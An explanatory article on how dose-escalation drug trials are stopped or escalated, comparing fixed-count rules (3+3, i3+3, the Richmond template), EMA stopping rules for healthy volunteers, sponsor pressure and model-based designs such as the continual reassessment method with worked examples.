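# Prespecified stopping rules and investigator judgment in dose-escalation trials

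## How a dose-escalation trial proceeds and who can stop it

A dose-escalation trial is an early test of a drug in people, often the first, in which successive small groups of participants, called cohorts, receive higher doses. Researchers use it to learn how the body handles the drug and what harm the drug does at each dose, so that they can choose a sensible dose for later, larger trials. Everyone in a cohort receives the same dose, and nobody in the next cohort receives a higher one until someone has reviewed how the previous cohort fared. Because animal studies give only a rough idea of what a drug will do in humans, each increase is made with incomplete information, and whether to make it is the main safety decision of the trial.

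The sponsor is the company or institution that initiates, manages or finances the trial and is legally responsible for it. It is often the drug's maker but can also be a university or hospital. The investigator is the doctor responsible for the participants at a site, such as a hospital ward or research clinic. Both work from the protocol, a document that sets out the doses, the measurements, the cohort sizes and the conditions for continuing. It also contains the stopping rules, which halt dosing or escalation as soon as specified conditions are met.

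Important changes to the protocol during a trial count as substantial amendments, which regulators and an ethics committee must approve first. In the European Union, the main text on early trials is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). Under it, a sponsor needs a substantial amendment to exceed the protocol's maximum exposure or to depart from its criteria for raising the dose. A protocol may let reviewers take longer over the data when something unexpected turns up, but shortening the review always requires an amendment.

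### One drug, three cohorts

In an imaginary trial, a sponsor plans to test an antibody against solid tumours at doses of 1, 3 and 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, infused every two weeks in 28-day treatment cycles. *A phase 1b, multicentre, dose escalation, safety and pharmacokinetics study of tilvestamab* reports a real ovarian cancer trial with the same doses and cycle, but that trial enrolled four patients per cohort, while the imaginary one enrols three.

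The starting dose comes from laboratory and animal work. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, describe the usual approach as conservative, with trials starting far below the highest dose that researchers think will be safe and increasing towards it. Traditionally, the first increase is 100%, followed by 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% for every later step.

The first patient receives 1 mg/kg, and the investigator watches her for 48 hours before dosing the other two, so that a severe reaction would harm one patient instead of three. The EMA expects this precaution, called sentinel dosing, in every cohort unless the sponsor has a clear scientific reason to omit it. Over the following weeks, the site's staff examine the patients, record their heart rhythm and blood pressure, test their blood and ask about symptoms. They also measure how much of the drug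 is in the blood and how long it stays there (its pharmacokinetics) and, where possible, what it does to its target in the body (its pharmacodynamics).

Two of the three patients feel sick and the third is unusually tired. Each of these is an adverse event, which is any harmful event in a participant, whatever its cause, including a broken wrist after a fall on the ice. If someone judges that the drug at least possibly caused the event, it is an adverse reaction. That judgment is called attribution.

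Severity is assessed separately, and cancer trials commonly use the five grades in the US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). Grade 1 is mild, grade 2 is moderate, grade 3 is severe or medically significant but not immediately life-threatening, grade 4 is life-threatening, and grade 5 is death. Regulators also use the term "serious", which does not mean the same as severe. In EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international standard for running trials, an event is serious if it kills, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or keeps them there, causes lasting disability or results in a birth defect. Other important medical events can also qualify. A severe headache that passes in an evening, for example, may not be serious.

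No adverse event in the first cohort exceeds grade 2. At the end of the cycle, the reviewers look at all three patients' data and escalate the dose to 3 mg/kg.

In the second cohort one patient's liver enzymes rise to grade 3 on day 15, and the investigator thinks the drug may be responsible. Under this protocol that is a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), an adverse reaction that the protocol defines as severe enough to count against raising the dose. The DLT definition in *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine*, a trial of a two-drug cancer treatment, included a platelet count below 25,000, most grade 3 reactions outside the blood and a treatment delay of more than three weeks. It excluded fatigue, and it counted nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea only if supportive treatment failed to control them.

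One DLT among three patients is weak evidence either way, so the reviewers repeat the dose in three more. None of the newcomers has a DLT, and the trial moves up to 5 mg/kg. (The imaginary protocol uses the 3+3 design, a fixed rule that decides the next dose from the number of DLTs among three or six patients.)

At 5 mg/kg, one patient's platelet count collapses and another has diarrhoea that no treatment controls. Because two of the three patients have had DLTs, the reviewers stop escalating and lower the dose, either to 3 mg/kg or, if the protocol allows it, to a dose in between. If 3 mg/kg proves tolerable, it becomes the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose whose risk of a DLT is still acceptable. The trial's designers decide in advance what share of patients with a DLT they will accept at the chosen dose. This share is the target toxicity level, which *Adding flexibility to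 clinical trial designs*, a guide for trial teams, puts at around 20 to 33% in most cases.

The reviewers have now raised, repeated and lowered the dose. They could also have paused or ended the trial. If a patient in the third cohort had died of a brain haemorrhage that might have come from the drug, the cancer or neither, the sponsor would probably have suspended dosing while doctors looked for the cause. The trial could then have resumed or ended. In *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A*, a trial in healthy adults, meeting a stopping criterion led to a temporary halt. A committee that knew which participants had received the drug and which had received a placebo would then assess whether the drug had caused the event and decide whether escalation could continue.

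Deciding after one cycle keeps the trial short, but a reaction that appears in the third month comes too late for the decision on the next cohort. Jaki and colleagues noted that the designs in use at the time did not account for late toxicities or for milder ones that add up. The EMA asks reviewers to go back over the data from all earlier cohorts at each decision, which catches some of these events, but only after other people have received a higher dose.

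### Healthy volunteers and cancer patients

The imaginary antibody went to people with cancer, but most other kinds of drug go first to healthy volunteers. These trials typically enroll 20 to 80 volunteers in cohorts of three to six (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018, *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*). The volunteers get no medical benefit and live in the research clinic, sometimes for weeks. In the United States, they earn roughly $100 to $300 a day (Fisher and Walker, 2019, *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*).

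Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit that could offset an injury, so the aim is to stay well below the doses that cause one. EMA wants their first dose to be lower than the dose at which the drug starts to work, unless the sponsor can strongly justify a higher one. The highest exposure should generally stay within the range in which the drug has its intended effect. Reviewers compare that limit with the highest exposure in any single volunteer, because an average could hide one person who absorbed far more than the rest. EMA considers a search for the MTD inappropriate in healthy people, and a single serious adverse reaction is enough to stop dosing. Practice varies, however. *A phase I, randomized study to evaluate the safety, tolerability, and pharmacokinetics* of mefunidone describes a plan to raise the dose in healthy volunteers until the trial reached either the MTD or a stopping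 criterion.

Cancer trials have traditionally sought the MTD deliberately. Most participants have late-stage disease, and other treatments have failed them. Jaki and colleagues trace the search to an assumption about older chemotherapy, that a more toxic dose is also more effective. If that is true, the highest tolerable dose gives patients the best chance. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), guidance from the US drug regulator, adds that patients and doctors accepted substantial toxicity because they had no effective alternative.

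The same guidance questions whether the assumption still holds. Many newer cancer drugs act on a particular molecular pathway, and a dose below the MTD may work about as well with less harm. Patients may also take these drugs for years, so even mild diarrhoea can lead them to stop treatment. FDA now recommends that sponsors compare several doses before they apply for approval. But the trials that support approval still often use the MTD or the highest dose tested.

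The difference in aim leads to very different amounts of harm. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of trials at Pfizer's own research units, in which 11,028 healthy volunteers had 34 serious adverse events (0.31%), none of them fatal or life-threatening. *Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults*, a nine-year record from one cancer centre, reports grade 3 events in 54.7% of enrolments in phase I trials (the earliest stage of testing in people) and grade 4 events in 27%. In *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, Waligora, Bala and colleagues (2018) pooled trials with 4,604 patients and found a fatal adverse event rate of 2.09%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the cancer patients were young and already very ill, and an adverse event is not necessarily caused by the drug.

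In the cancer centre's record, more than half of the phase I enrolments involved a grade 3 event, but only 12 DLTs occurred, in 8.1% of enrolments. A severe event counts as a DLT only if it meets the protocol's definition, which usually specifies the type of event, the period in which it must occur, and that the drug is a possible cause. The count used to decide the next dose therefore excludes many severe events.

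Some healthy volunteers have been seriously harmed, although the average risk is low. In London in 2006, six men received the antibody TGN1412 at nearly the same time, and all six needed intensive care. In Rennes in 2016, a volunteer died after repeated daily doses of 50 mg of the compound BIA 10-2474, although single doses of up to 100 mg had raised no concern. Karakunnel and colleagues recount that EMA issued its guideline after the London trial and revised it after the death in Rennes.

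### What can stop, and who can stop it

"Stopping" can mean four different things. The narrowest is to stop one participant's dosing while everyone else continues. A trial can also stop dosing within a cohort, for instance when the sentinel participant reacts badly before the others receive the drug. It can stop escalating, which rules out higher doses but may leave the current or lower ones in use, as happened with the imaginary antibody. Finally, the whole trial can end. EMA wants the protocol to cover each of these levels and to state whether a given stop is temporary or final. The distinction is easy to miss in practice, because a trial that "met its stopping rule" may have closed permanently or only paused for a week while one participant's blood tests were checked.

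Participants can stop taking the drug or leave the trial at any time without penalty. The investigator, or another qualified doctor on the team, is responsible for their medical care and can withhold a dose that would endanger them. Under good clinical practice, as the EMA sets it out, investigators must otherwise follow the protocol except to remove an immediate hazard. They can also suspend their own part in a trial without the sponsor's prior agreement, provided they promptly inform the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulators and explain why. Any other sites may continue.

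The sponsor can suspend or end the entire trial. An ethics committee can in effect do the same by withdrawing its approval. In the United States, the FDA can place a trial on clinical hold if it finds that participants face an unreasonable and significant risk.

A safety review committee, made up mostly of sponsor staff and investigators, usually makes the routine decision on each escalation. Some trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, whose members come from outside the trial and advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it. In the *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study*, such a committee reviews the data after the first baby at each dose, after each cohort of three and after any suspected dose-limiting event.

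### Sponsor pressure

Many people can stop a trial, but the sponsor plans it, pays for it and usually has staff present when the committee decides whether to continue. Sponsor pressure is the influence of the sponsor's interests on that decision. It can occur even if nobody acts in bad faith or mentions those interests.

Some of it is about time and money. The imaginary trial needed four successive groups of patients to test three doses. At 28 days per group, observation alone takes 16 weeks, not counting recruitment, sentinel periods and meetings, and the sponsor pays staff throughout. FDA describes development programmes that move rapidly from dose-finding into the trials that support approval, where a delay in one holds up the other. EMA states that sponsors should not trade safety for faster data or easier logistics.

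The sponsor may also want a particular result. It may want a high dose, believing that more drug will shrink more tumours, or one with few recorded toxicities to worry regulators and prescribing doctors. These wishes can conflict over which dose to choose, but both give the sponsor a reason to prefer that a borderline adverse event not count as a DLT.

When a committee raises the dose after an ambiguous case, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is responding to budget pressure, trying to help patients, or both. A trial that raises doses slowly gives many cancer patients a dose too small to help them. For this reason, *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* treats rapid escalation as a key principle, alongside limiting DLTs.

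The pressure can affect the rule, the data or the people who decide. When the patient's liver enzymes rose at 3 mg/kg, the protocol could already have been written by the sponsor to count such a rise only if it lasted more than a week. Alternatively, someone could have attributed the rise to another medicine the patient was taking. The cohort would then have had no DLTs, and the next patients would have gone straight to 5 mg/kg, the dose that proved too toxic. Or the rise could have been recorded as a DLT, but committee members who work for the sponsor, or hope to run its next trial, could have persuaded themselves to raise the dose anyway.

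Which way of choosing the next dose best withstands this pressure? AI developers face a similar question when they promise to add safeguards or stop work once a model reaches a stated capability, since they too have a stake in the decision. Drug trials use three main methods. The first is a rule, fixed in advance, under which a given count of toxic reactions always leads to the same next step. The second is a model-based design, in which a statistical model recommends a dose based on the results from every cohort so far. The third is to trust the judgment of the investigators and sponsor staff who know the patients and the drug, including their judgment about when to override a rule or a model.

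## The case for fixed counts of adverse reactions

Under a fixed count, the number of patients who have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) determines the next dose. If two of three patients have a DLT, the dose comes down, regardless of who sits on the committee or how much the sponsor has spent. The first argument for this approach is that regulators and an ethics committee approve the count before any participant receives the drug. The sponsor already has a stake in the drug by then, but nobody knows which patients will react, at which dose, or whose plans the count will upset. A sponsor can still propose a lenient rule, but it must do so in writing, and the regulators and ethics committee can refuse it. The EMA wants protocols precise enough for regulators to scrutinise, with "unambiguous" stopping rules that halt dosing at once.

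A count is also easy to check. A nurse or a regulator's inspector can take the protocol and the list of DLTs and work out what should have happened next, without software or a statistician. *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu, Wang and Ji, 2019) attributes the popularity of the 3+3 design to this simplicity. It also describes resistance to mTPI, a design that derives its decisions from a statistical model. If the target toxicity level is 30% and three of six patients have DLTs, mTPI can recommend treating more people at the same dose. That is optimal by the design's own criteria, but ethics committees and regulators have objected to decisions of this kind because half the patients had a DLT when the target was 30%.

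### Binding oneself in advance

Economists long had a good argument against fixed rules, which Stanley Fischer recounts in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. Discretion seemed certain to be the better choice because officials who had it could always do whatever a good rule would have required. The same argument applies to a safety review committee. It could follow the 3+3 count whenever the count made sense and depart from it otherwise, so binding the committee to the count seems to have only disadvantages.

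*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that always doing what is best at the time can produce a worse result than following a fixed rule. Suppose a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but would find dams and levees worth their cost once the houses were there. People expect it to build the dams, so they build the houses, and everyone ends up worse off than if the government had been unable to give way. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everybody copy it, but few people would spend money on inventing if the government allowed this.

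The officials in these examples have the right goals and think about the future. Kydland and Prescott stress that the failure is "not due to myopia". It arises because people act early on what they expect officials to do later, and by the time the officials decide, those actions can no longer be changed. The committee that awarded them the Nobel Prize (2004) called this a time consistency problem.

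Only part of the argument carries over to drug trials. Kydland and Prescott accept that choosing the best action at each step works well in a "game against nature", and a drug's toxicity does not depend on whether the committee is expected to be lenient. But a sponsor that expects leniency may well behave differently. It can book beds for the next cohort, manufacture the higher doses and announce a date for the next trial. If an ambiguous result then arrives, stopping is expensive, and a committee that weighs all the costs may honestly conclude that the escalation should continue. If everyone knows that two DLTs among three patients will end the escalation, the sponsor has less reason to risk making those preparations early.

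Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict. In a drug trial, people's goals often conflict, which is a more familiar reason to want a rule.

The political theorist Jon Elster has written about that kind of reason since the 1970s, calling it precommitment or self-binding. His standard example is Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. In Elster's definition, which Verbeek (2007) sets out, a person commits herself by acting now in a way that leaves her fewer options later. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster says people want to guard against passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time.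 They do so by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them or keeping themselves ignorant of them.

A stopping rule in a trial works mostly by making it slower and harder to raise the dose. Once the count of adverse reactions reaches the limit, the sponsor can still ask for a higher dose, but it must justify the request in a substantial amendment and wait for approval. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view of precommitment as a calm decision that prevents later ones driven by emotion. In a trial, that emotion need not be greed, because an investigator whose patients are dying on a dose too low to help them has an honourable reason to want a higher one.

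Elster later came to doubt that political constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to the same book, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with telling him that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Seip's remark describes drug trials fairly well. The sponsor writes the protocol, but regulators hold the sponsor to it, and it also binds the investigators. This arrangement helps against sponsor pressure, because a sponsor could release itself from a rule that bound it only by its own choice.

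In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) raises a difficulty for precommitment by asking his students how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, the earlier Ulysses is plainly wiser. In a trial, the later decision-makers know more because they have seen patients on the drug, while the people who set the count had animal data and some informed guesses. The precommitment argument is therefore strongest when the new evidence is ambiguous and the pressure to continue is high, and weaker when the evidence is clear and the rule failed to foresee it.

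### The 3+3 design, step by step

The 3+3 design is the most widely used fixed-count rule in cancer trials. Cui (2026) describes its steps in the statistics textbook *The Statistical Compass*, starting with three patients receiving the current dose.

- If none of them has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- If exactly one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. If none of the newcomers has a DLT, the trial moves up. If any of them does, the dose comes down or escalation stops.
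- If two or three have a DLT, the dose comes down or escalation stops.

Under this design the MTD is the highest dose at which no more than one of six patients had a DLT. In the imaginary antibody trial, nobody had a DLT at 1 mg/kg, one of six patients did at 3 mg/kg, and two of three did at 5 mg/kg. The MTD is therefore 3 mg/kg, and finding it took twelve patients and required only counting the DLTs at each dose.

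The design has a reputation for caution, which some school algebra can test. Suppose that every patient at a given dose has the same chance p of a DLT, and that one patient's reaction has no bearing on another's. The trial can get past this dose in two ways:

- None of the first three patients has a DLT. Each escapes one with probability 1 − p, so all three do with probability (1 − p)³.
- Exactly one of the first three has a DLT and none of the next three does. Any of the three could be the unlucky one, so exactly one DLT has probability 3p(1 − p)². Multiplying by (1 − p)³ for the second group gives 3p(1 − p)⁵.

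The chance of escalating is the sum of the two, (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| True risk of a DLT at the dose | Escalates after three patients | Escalates after six patients | Escalates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

When the true risk of a DLT is 50%, about one trial in six still moves on to a higher dose. Nearly a third do at a risk of 40%, which is more than most cancer trials accept, and about half do at 30%. The opposite error is also common. When the true risk is 20%, which many trials would accept, 29% of trials fail to go higher.

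Most of this comes from the small numbers. Even if the true risk of a DLT is 30%, three patients in a row will avoid one about a third of the time, and any rule that decides on so few people will sometimes be wrong. Escalating also doesn't declare a dose safe. The next cohort will often reveal the mistake, since a higher dose usually carries a higher risk, but the patients in that cohort suffer the reactions that reveal it.

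Whatever caution the 3+3 design provides comes largely from repetition. If a trial's first three doses carry risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, the chance of getting past the first two is 0.906 × 0.709, so 64% of such trials reach the third dose and only 32% go beyond it. Without the middle dose, 91% would reach the dose with a 30% risk. The spacing of the doses can therefore matter as much as the count, and the sponsor proposes the spacing. EMA expects the protocol to state the largest permitted increase between cohorts, so regulators at least see that choice too.

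As Cui points out, one more DLT among six patients reverses the decision, so a single disputed case can determine whether the next patients get a higher dose. The percentages in the table hold only if staff record every DLT and reviewers follow the rule.

### Stricter counts for healthy volunteers

In a 3+3 trial, if one of the first three patients at a dose has a dose-limiting toxicity, investigators treat three more at the same dose. The rules for trials in healthy volunteers allow much less toxicity.

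Under the minimum rules in EMA's 2017 guideline, dosing stops if one volunteer has a serious adverse reaction or if two in the same cohort have severe ones. The two severe reactions can be different, such as a rash in one volunteer and a headache in another. EMA gives no number for moderate reactions, but it asks sponsors to consider criteria that reflect how many volunteers have them, whether one person has several at once, and whether similar drugs have caused the same reactions. Sponsors should also look at changes from each volunteer's own starting values, because a blood result can rise sharply and still fall within the normal range.

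A limit on exposure to the drug can stop a trial before anyone falls ill. Protocols define it as the drug's peak level in the blood or total exposure over time. The EMA wants sponsors to consider the point at which the drug fully blocks or activates its target, since a higher dose beyond that point would add risk without adding effect.

Once a dose has met a stopping rule for escalation, the trial may not repeat it. The trial may then give only a lower or intermediate dose, and only if the protocol allows for one. Without this ban, a sponsor could repeat the dose until a cohort did not meet the rule, then treat that cohort's result as the true one.

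After a temporary stop, dosing may resume without a substantial amendment only if the review's conclusion falls fully within conditions the protocol already set for that stopping rule. A protocol might, for example, allow dosing to resume if the volunteer who fell ill turns out to have received the placebo. Otherwise, the sponsor must apply for an amendment that justifies the proposed dose and the decision to continue, and describes any extra monitoring.

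These rules are still in force. The 2017 revision of the guideline took effect in February 2018, and the European Medicines Agency's web page, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*, still listed it as the current version in August 2026.

Rules that require action after the first serious reaction are much stricter than the 3+3 design, but small cohorts limit them in the same way. If a dose causes a serious reaction in one person in ten, a cohort of six has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of having none, in which case the rule isn't triggered.

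### A worked case: the Richmond template

The EMA leaves the handling of moderate reactions to sponsors. Coates, Täubel and Lorch (2018) provide a one-page table of reaction counts for this purpose in *Practical risk management in early phase clinical trials*. All three are doctors at Richmond Pharmacology, a London unit that runs early trials, and they wrote the table for their own use.

The template separates three decisions: whether the affected volunteer gets another dose, whether the rest of the cohort does, and whether the trial may proceed to higher doses or later stages. It counts people rather than reactions, because someone who has had one side effect is more likely to have others, and three complaints from one person are weak evidence of the drug's effect on everyone else. Similar reactions in several people are better evidence, so the template sets a lower threshold for reactions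 in the same organ class, such as the digestive system. It also accounts for whether the reactions show signs of reversing.

| Reaction | Number of volunteers at which the cohort's dosing stops |
|---|---|
| Mild | No limit |
| Moderate, reversing | 3 in the same organ class, or 4 in total |
| Moderate, not reversing | 2 |
| Severe but not serious, reversing | 2 |
| Severe but not serious, not reversing | 1 |
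| Serious | 1 |
| Life-threatening or fatal | 1, and all dosing in the trial stops |

In a hypothetical trial, eight healthy volunteers take a new tablet every day for a week. On day 2 one vomits repeatedly but recovers by evening. The investigator grades the vomiting as moderate and thinks the tablet may have caused it. At this grade, the template lets the investigator continue, change, pause or end that volunteer's dosing. The other seven keep taking the tablet.

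On day 3 a second volunteer has moderate diarrhoea, which also passes. Vomiting and diarrhoea both belong to the digestive system, so the count is now two. That night the first volunteer gets stomach cramps, but the count stays at two because he has already been counted. On day 4 a third volunteer has moderate nausea, the count reaches three, and dosing stops for the whole cohort. The trial can continue at lower doses, but the sponsor needs a substantial amendment before giving anyone this dose or a higher one.

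If the third volunteer had had a headache instead of nausea, the cohort would have continued until a fourth person had a moderate reaction of any kind. If the vomiting and diarrhoea had shown no sign of easing, the reactions of two volunteers would have stopped it on day 3. EMA's minimum rules would not have stopped the trial, because nobody in this example had a severe or serious reaction.

The template is stricter than EMA about restarting. Coates and colleagues require an amendment after every stop that the rules impose on a cohort or trial, even a temporary one, whereas EMA allows the protocol to specify conditions for resuming. Requiring an amendment takes the decision to restart away from the people who most want the trial to continue, but it also makes them wait for regulators after a false alarm.

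Applying the table still requires some judgment. Coates and colleagues concede that reversibility is hard to define and leave it to an experienced clinician. They advise erring on the side of caution if the clinician has to decide before the next dose is due. Investigators also decide whether a reaction is moderate or severe, and whether the drug may have caused it.

Sponsors can adapt the counts to the drug before the trial starts, with the regulator's approval. For a new painkiller that acts like an opioid, Coates and colleagues would exempt nausea, dizziness and constipation up to a stated severity, because these effects show that the drug is reaching its target. Confusion or breathlessness would remain unacceptable at any grade. The counts can also be adapted for hospital stays. A volunteer with a moderate reaction may spend a night in hospital only because no senior doctor was free to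 see them. The stay makes the reaction "serious", and one such reaction would stop the cohort. The unit has therefore run trials in which a moderate serious reaction counts as severe but not serious, so it takes two to stop dosing.

Changes like these are sensible, but a sponsor could also use them to quietly weaken a rule. To prevent this, the sponsor must propose them before it knows which exemption it will need. *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, which summarises a meeting of drug researchers, includes Täubel's description of the general idea. He compared a protocol to a playing field with set boundaries, inside which the team is free to respond to what it finds.

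Coates and colleagues write that the unit has used the template since early 2016, and that the UK regulator approved it, or an adapted version, for all of the unit's first-in-human and other early trials. This is good evidence that detailed counts are workable in complex trials. The paper has no data on injuries prevented or trials halted needlessly, so it can't show whether three moderate reactions is a better limit than two or five.

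### A count with a stated target

Statisticians mainly criticize the 3+3 design for having no explicit target risk. Cui accepts that some trials might tolerate the 49% chance of escalating past a dose with a 30% risk, but objects that nobody had to declare the target or the trade-off before using the rule. Liu and colleagues infer a target of roughly 17% from the definition of the MTD, which accepts one DLT in six patients but not two. A sponsor that wants a 30% target and picks the 3+3 design out of habit is using a rule built for about half that risk.

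The other complaint is that each decision ignores the results at other doses. One DLT among three patients at the fourth dose leads to the same next step whether several patients at lower doses had DLTs or none did. Designs that use more of the data generally perform better in simulations.

Liu and colleagues responded with a better counting rule, the i3+3 design, in which the "i" stands for "interval". The trial team first sets a target toxicity rate and an acceptable range around it, such as 30% with a range of 25 to 35%. After each cohort, the team divides the number of DLTs at the current dose by the number of patients treated at that dose. If the result is below the range, the dose goes up, and if it is within the range, the next cohort gets the same dose.

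If the DLT rate is above the range, the team recalculates it with one DLT fewer. If the new rate is below the range, a single patient has made the difference between a dose that looks too toxic and one that looks too weak. There are then too few data to judge, and the next cohort gets the same dose. Otherwise the team lowers the dose. For example, suppose the target is 17% and the range is 12 to 22%. One DLT in three patients is 33%, which is above the range, but no DLTs in three would be 0%, which is below it, so the dose stays the same. Two DLTs in three are 67%, and one fewer would still leave 33%, so the team lowers the dose.

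| DLTs at the current dose | 3+3 | i3+3, target 17% (range 12–22%) | i3+3, target 30% (range 25–35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Up | Up | Up |
| 1 of 3 | Same dose | Same dose | Same dose |
| 2 of 3 | Down | Down | Down |
| 1 of 6 | Up | Same dose | Up |
| 2 of 6 | Down | Down | Same dose |
| 3 of 6 | Down | Down | Down |

The i3+3 and 3+3 designs make the same decisions after three patients, but after six the i3+3 decision depends on the stated target DLT rate. With a target of 17%, an i3+3 trial can escalate within the first six patients only if none of the first three has a DLT. If the true risk is 30%, the chance of this is 34%, compared with 49% under the 3+3 design. With a target of 30%, the i3+3 chance of escalating within six patients is also 49% at that risk, and if two of six patients have DLTs, the trial treats another cohort at the same dose instead of reducing it. The i3+3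 design is therefore not always more cautious than the 3+3. Its advantage is that the sponsor must state in writing how much toxicity it will accept, so a regulator can challenge the figure.

A sponsor could try to get round this by choosing a very wide range. Liu and colleagues give 10 to 60% as an example of a range with no clinical meaning, and recommend keeping the limits within a fifth of the target, or 24 to 36% for a 30% target.

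The design's safety limits do require some statistics. If the data make it more than 95% probable that a dose's risk exceeds the target, the trial drops that dose and all higher ones. If this happens at the lowest dose, the trial ends. A computer can work out these limits beforehand, so investigators still take a printed table of decisions into the trial. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, i3+3 performed nearly as well as the leading model-based designs.

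Fixed-count designs only partly address the complaint that they ignore results from other doses. Each decision to move up or down uses results from the current dose alone. Earlier results have some influence, because a trial usually reaches a dose only if the one below it looked acceptable. The i3+3 design combines results across doses only at the end, when the team selects the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). If a lower dose appears more toxic than the next one up, which is probably due to chance, the method replaces both estimates with a weighted average. It then picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, excluding any dose whose estimated risk is above the accepted range.

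Liu and colleagues defend counts only for the standard trial, where safety restrictions already limit a model so much that a good table can come close to its decisions. They consider models better in general, since a model can use data from earlier trials, handle many closely spaced doses and allow for toxicities that appear late. They also urge caution when a dose has had only one or two patients, because i3+3 may recommend staying at a dose that has just caused a DLT in the only person to receive it.

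## The case for statistical models that recommend the next dose

Rules based on fixed counts make little use of results from other doses. A model-based design uses every patient's results to estimate the risk at every dose, including doses that nobody has received, and recommends the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the level agreed for the trial.

The sponsor has to state that risk in advance, as it does with the i3+3 design. Statisticians can also test the whole design on thousands of simulated patients before any real patient takes the drug, and adjust it if it performs poorly. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a working group of British trial methodologists who advise against using the 3+3 design at all.

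### The continual reassessment method, step by step

The best-known model-based design is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which the statistician John O'Quigley and two colleagues published in 1990. The imaginary antibody trial, with doses of 1, 3 and 5 mg/kg, can show how it works.

The team first sets the target toxicity level, which is 25% in this example. Clinicians then guess the risk of a DLT at each dose, using animal studies, similar drugs and their own experience. Statisticians call this set of guesses the skeleton. The guesses must rise with the dose, and here they are 9%, 25% and 49%.

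Next, the team chooses a dose-toxicity curve, a formula that can shift all the guesses up or down together. One simple formula raises each guess to a power. A power of 1 leaves the guesses unchanged, squaring lowers them to describe a less toxic drug, and taking square roots raises them to describe a more toxic one. A real CRM uses a continuous range of powers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

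| Curve | Risk at 1 mg/kg | Risk at 3 mg/kg | Risk at 5 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder than expected | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| As expected | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| Harsher than expected | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Before the trial, the statistician gives each curve a weight of one third. After each cohort, the statistician multiplies each weight by the probability of the cohort's results under that curve, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

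None of the first three patients has a DLT at 1 mg/kg. The probability of that is 98% under the milder curve, 75% under the expected one and 34% under the harsher one, so the weights become 47%, 36% and 17%. The estimated risk at a dose is the weighted average of the three curves' risks at that dose. At 3 mg/kg, it is 0.47 × 6% + 0.36 × 25% + 0.17 × 50%, or about 20%. At 5 mg/kg, it is 41%. The CRM recommends 3 mg/kg because its estimate is closest to the target.

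The same calculation follows every cohort:

| Results so far | Estimate at 1 mg/kg | Estimate at 3 mg/kg | Estimate at 5 mg/kg | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 27% | 48% | 1 mg/kg, as a precaution |
| 0 of 3 at 1 mg/kg | 9% | 20% | 41% | 3 mg/kg |
| Then 1 of 3 at 3 mg/kg | 11% | 25% | 47% | 3 mg/kg |
| Then 0 of 3 at 3 mg/kg | 6% | 18% | 38% | 3 mg/kg |

The two designs differ in the last row. The 3+3 design moved up to 5 mg/kg, where two of three patients had DLTs. Under the CRM, another three patients would first have been treated at 3 mg/kg, because the estimated DLT rate at that dose (18%) was closer to the target than the estimate for 5 mg/kg (38%). If none of those three patients had a DLT, the estimate for 5 mg/kg would fall to 33% and the CRM would recommend that dose.

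If the trial had gone to 5 mg/kg anyway, the two DLTs there would have raised the estimate for 3 mg/kg from 18% to 23%, even though no more patients had received 3 mg/kg. Statisticians call this borrowing information across doses. The CRM would then have chosen 3 mg/kg as the MTD, as the 3+3 design did.

### Guarding against overdoses

Choosing the dose closest to the target treats a risk ten points too high as no worse than one ten points too low. Overdose control therefore bars any dose whose probability of being too toxic exceeds a set limit, commonly 25%. In escalation with overdose control (EWOC), "too toxic" means above the MTD. In the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), which can change both the height and the steepness of its curve, it usually means a DLT risk above about a third.

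For the antibody at 5 mg/kg, both the expected and the harsher curves put the risk above 33%. After nine patients, these curves have a combined weight of 53%, so overdose control bars the dose.

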